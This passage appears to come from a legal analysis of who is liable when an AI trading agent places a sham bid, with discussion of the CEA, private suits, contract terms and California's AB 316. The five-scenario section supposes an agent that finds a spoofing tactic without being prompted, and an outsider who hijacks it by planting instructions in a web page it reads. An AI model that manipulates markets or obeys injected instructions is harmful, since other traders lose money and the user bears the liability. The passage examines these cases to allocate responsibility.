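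Ooki DAO gives little support to the idea that Maria's agent is a person. Judge Orrick held an association of people liable, and Maria's agent has no such group behind it. The case would be more relevant if 200 people pooled their savings and voted each week on an agent's instructions. The CFTC could then sue the group without proving which member wrote the disputed instruction, though it would still need to prove the state of mind required for manipulation.

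### Claims by other traders

Section 22 of the CEA lets some traders sue for their actual losses. The traders who overpaid Maria's agent by $300 because of its sham bid could claim that they bought in a manipulated market. They would have to sue within two years and prove the same intent or recklessness that the CFTC must prove.

Few people would hire a lawyer over a share of $300. A class action is more realistic when one faulty agent trades for thousands of customers. The traders who sued Amaranth and its floor brokers eventually settled for $77.1 million.

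Section 22 also allows claims against people who wilfully aid or abet a violation, but only the CFTC can invoke control-person liability under section 13(b). If the provider has no assets but its founder is rich, the CFTC can use section 13(b) to pursue the founder, while a private trader cannot.

Congress protected registered exchanges from suits under the ordinary right to sue, but it allowed a separate claim when an exchange fails to enforce a rule it must enforce. The trader must prove that the exchange acted in bad faith and that its failure caused the loss. In *Sam Wong & Son v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a case about potato futures, the Second Circuit said bad faith could mean acting mainly out of self-interest or for another improper reason.

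An exchange that missed the sham bids because its software was badly adjusted was probably negligent, but negligence is not enough to make it liable to the traders. They would have a better claim if its managers had recognised the pattern and left the account open because the agent generated valuable fees. This protection also makes it easier for an exchange to act quickly, since an honest mistake in freezing Maria's account is unlikely to make it liable to her.

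Maria may want to bring her own claim to recover money from the provider or broker. The CFTC has a reparations procedure for customers with complaints against registered firms, which is usually simpler than going to court. Judge Leavy's opinion in *Dohmen-Ramirez* arose from a reparations complaint that a customer won against an advisory firm and its owner over their agent's fraud. The procedure doesn't cover an unregistered provider, so Maria would have to sue it in court or go to arbitration.

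### Contracts that leave the loss with the user

Maria will bear much of the loss because of agreements she accepted when she signed up. Exchanges hold her responsible for orders sent with her login, and brokers use similar terms when a customer lets someone else trade the account. FxCM's customer agreement, which the Eleventh Circuit quoted, made customers responsible for losses caused by any "Trading Agent" they allowed to control their account.

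Software companies typically supply their products "as is" and limit what they will pay if something goes wrong. Suppose the provider charges Maria $20 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees. If a faulty update costs her $15,000, she can recover at most $240 under the contract. The provider may also require her to indemnify it by repaying its costs if somebody sues over her agent's trades.

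These terms cannot prevent the CFTC from charging the provider, and they do not bind the strangers who traded with the agent. In California, a company cannot use a contract to avoid responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Courts in many states also refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross negligence.

Under CFTC Regulation 166.5, a registered firm can ask Maria to agree in advance to arbitrate disputes, but it generally cannot refuse her as a customer if she declines. An unregistered software provider is not bound by this rule and could require private arbitration in its terms of use.

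A large developer's contract with the provider may prohibit unlawful trading and require the provider to cover any claims. Even if the developer's new model caused the problem, a small provider could owe its customers compensation that it couldn't recover from the developer. Maria's compensation would then depend on how much money or insurance the provider had.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule could apply to the developer that trained the model, the provider that adapted it and Maria, who used it.

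The plaintiff still has to prove a claim. Defendants may dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and may present evidence that another party was at fault. The provider could therefore argue that a defect in the developer's model caused the loss, but neither company could blame the model as an independent wrongdoer.

The law helps Maria more than it helps the people who traded with her agent. She has a contract with the provider and could claim that it failed to test the agent with reasonable care. The other traders are strangers who lost only money, and California courts usually do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

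AB 316 also does not relieve the plaintiff of proving intent where a law requires it. If the provider argues that nobody on its staff meant to cancel the bid, it is denying part of the plaintiff's case, which is different from raising its AI's autonomy as a defence. The evidence for both arguments would be much the same, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The statute applies only to civil claims under state law, so it does not change what the CFTC must prove under the CEA.

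### Five versions of Maria's case

All five versions below use the sham bid for 40,000 contracts that earned the agent $300. The provider runs the agent on its own servers. The answers assume that the CEA covers the contracts.

| What happened | Who is probably liable | Under what | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria ordered the manipulation | Maria; also the provider if its staff knowingly helped | The spoofing ban and Rule 180.1; section 13(a) for the provider | Very sure for Maria if her instruction survives |
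| Maria or the provider ignored specific warnings | Whoever received the warnings and left the agent running | Rule 180.1, for recklessness; Rule 166.3 if a registered provider supervised badly | Fairly sure after repeated warnings, but no court has decided such a case |
| The agent found the tactic unprompted | Probably nobody for manipulation; possibly the provider for poor supervision | Rule 166.3, if the provider is registered or should be | Fairly sure for spoofing; less sure under Rule 180.1 if the provider skipped obvious tests |
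| An outsider hijacked the agent | The outsider | Rule 180.1, section 13(a) and the federal hacking law | Sure about the outsider's guilt; unsure who bears Maria's loss |
| The agent has no identifiable owner | Any person found to control it, or the company or association that holds the account | The CEA's definition of "person", together with the manipulation rules | Unsure, because identity and intent may both be missing |

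If Maria ordered the manipulation, the provider's position depends on who knew about her request. Edge's employees discussed the software with Sarao, but perhaps only a language model processed Maria's message. The provider would then have a good argument that nobody at the firm knew what she planned. That argument would be weaker if the provider's monitoring had flagged the message and an employee had approved the agent anyway.

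If both Maria and the provider ignored warnings, the CFTC could charge both and seek a larger penalty from the provider, which understood the agent better and could have fixed it for every customer.

If the agent found the tactic by itself, the exchange may be able to act even though the CFTC cannot. The exchange's rulebook is a contract, and it can make customers responsible for their agents' orders without proof of intent. The exchange could then suspend Maria's access or, if its rules allow, take back the $300.

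In the hijacking case, the outsider might have stolen the agent's key or planted instructions in a web page the agent read. The "causes" clause of section 13(a) fits both methods, because the outsider used someone else's software to carry out the scheme. The outsider would probably profit through a separate account that traded at the distorted price.

The trades would normally stand, because the people on the other side may be innocent too. Maria would have to pay for any losing contracts and then try to recover the money. Her claim against the provider would be stronger if the provider had stored her key carelessly than if the outsider had used a new attack that no firm knew how to stop. The exchange would be responsible only if its own security had failed or its rules gave her some other protection.

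An agent with no identifiable owner may still have an account with money in it. The exchange should freeze the account and require anyone who claims the balance to prove their identity. If a memberless company holds the account, the CFTC can sue the company but may lose a spoofing case if no human had the required intent.

The exchange or broker may also have broken its identification duties by opening the account. That could lead to a penalty, but it would not automatically compensate other traders. Suppose those traders proved that a person behind the agent had cheated them out of $30,000, and the frozen account held only $5,000. To recover the other $25,000 from the exchange under section 22, they would have to prove bad faith. A clerk's failure to notice a false address would not be enough.
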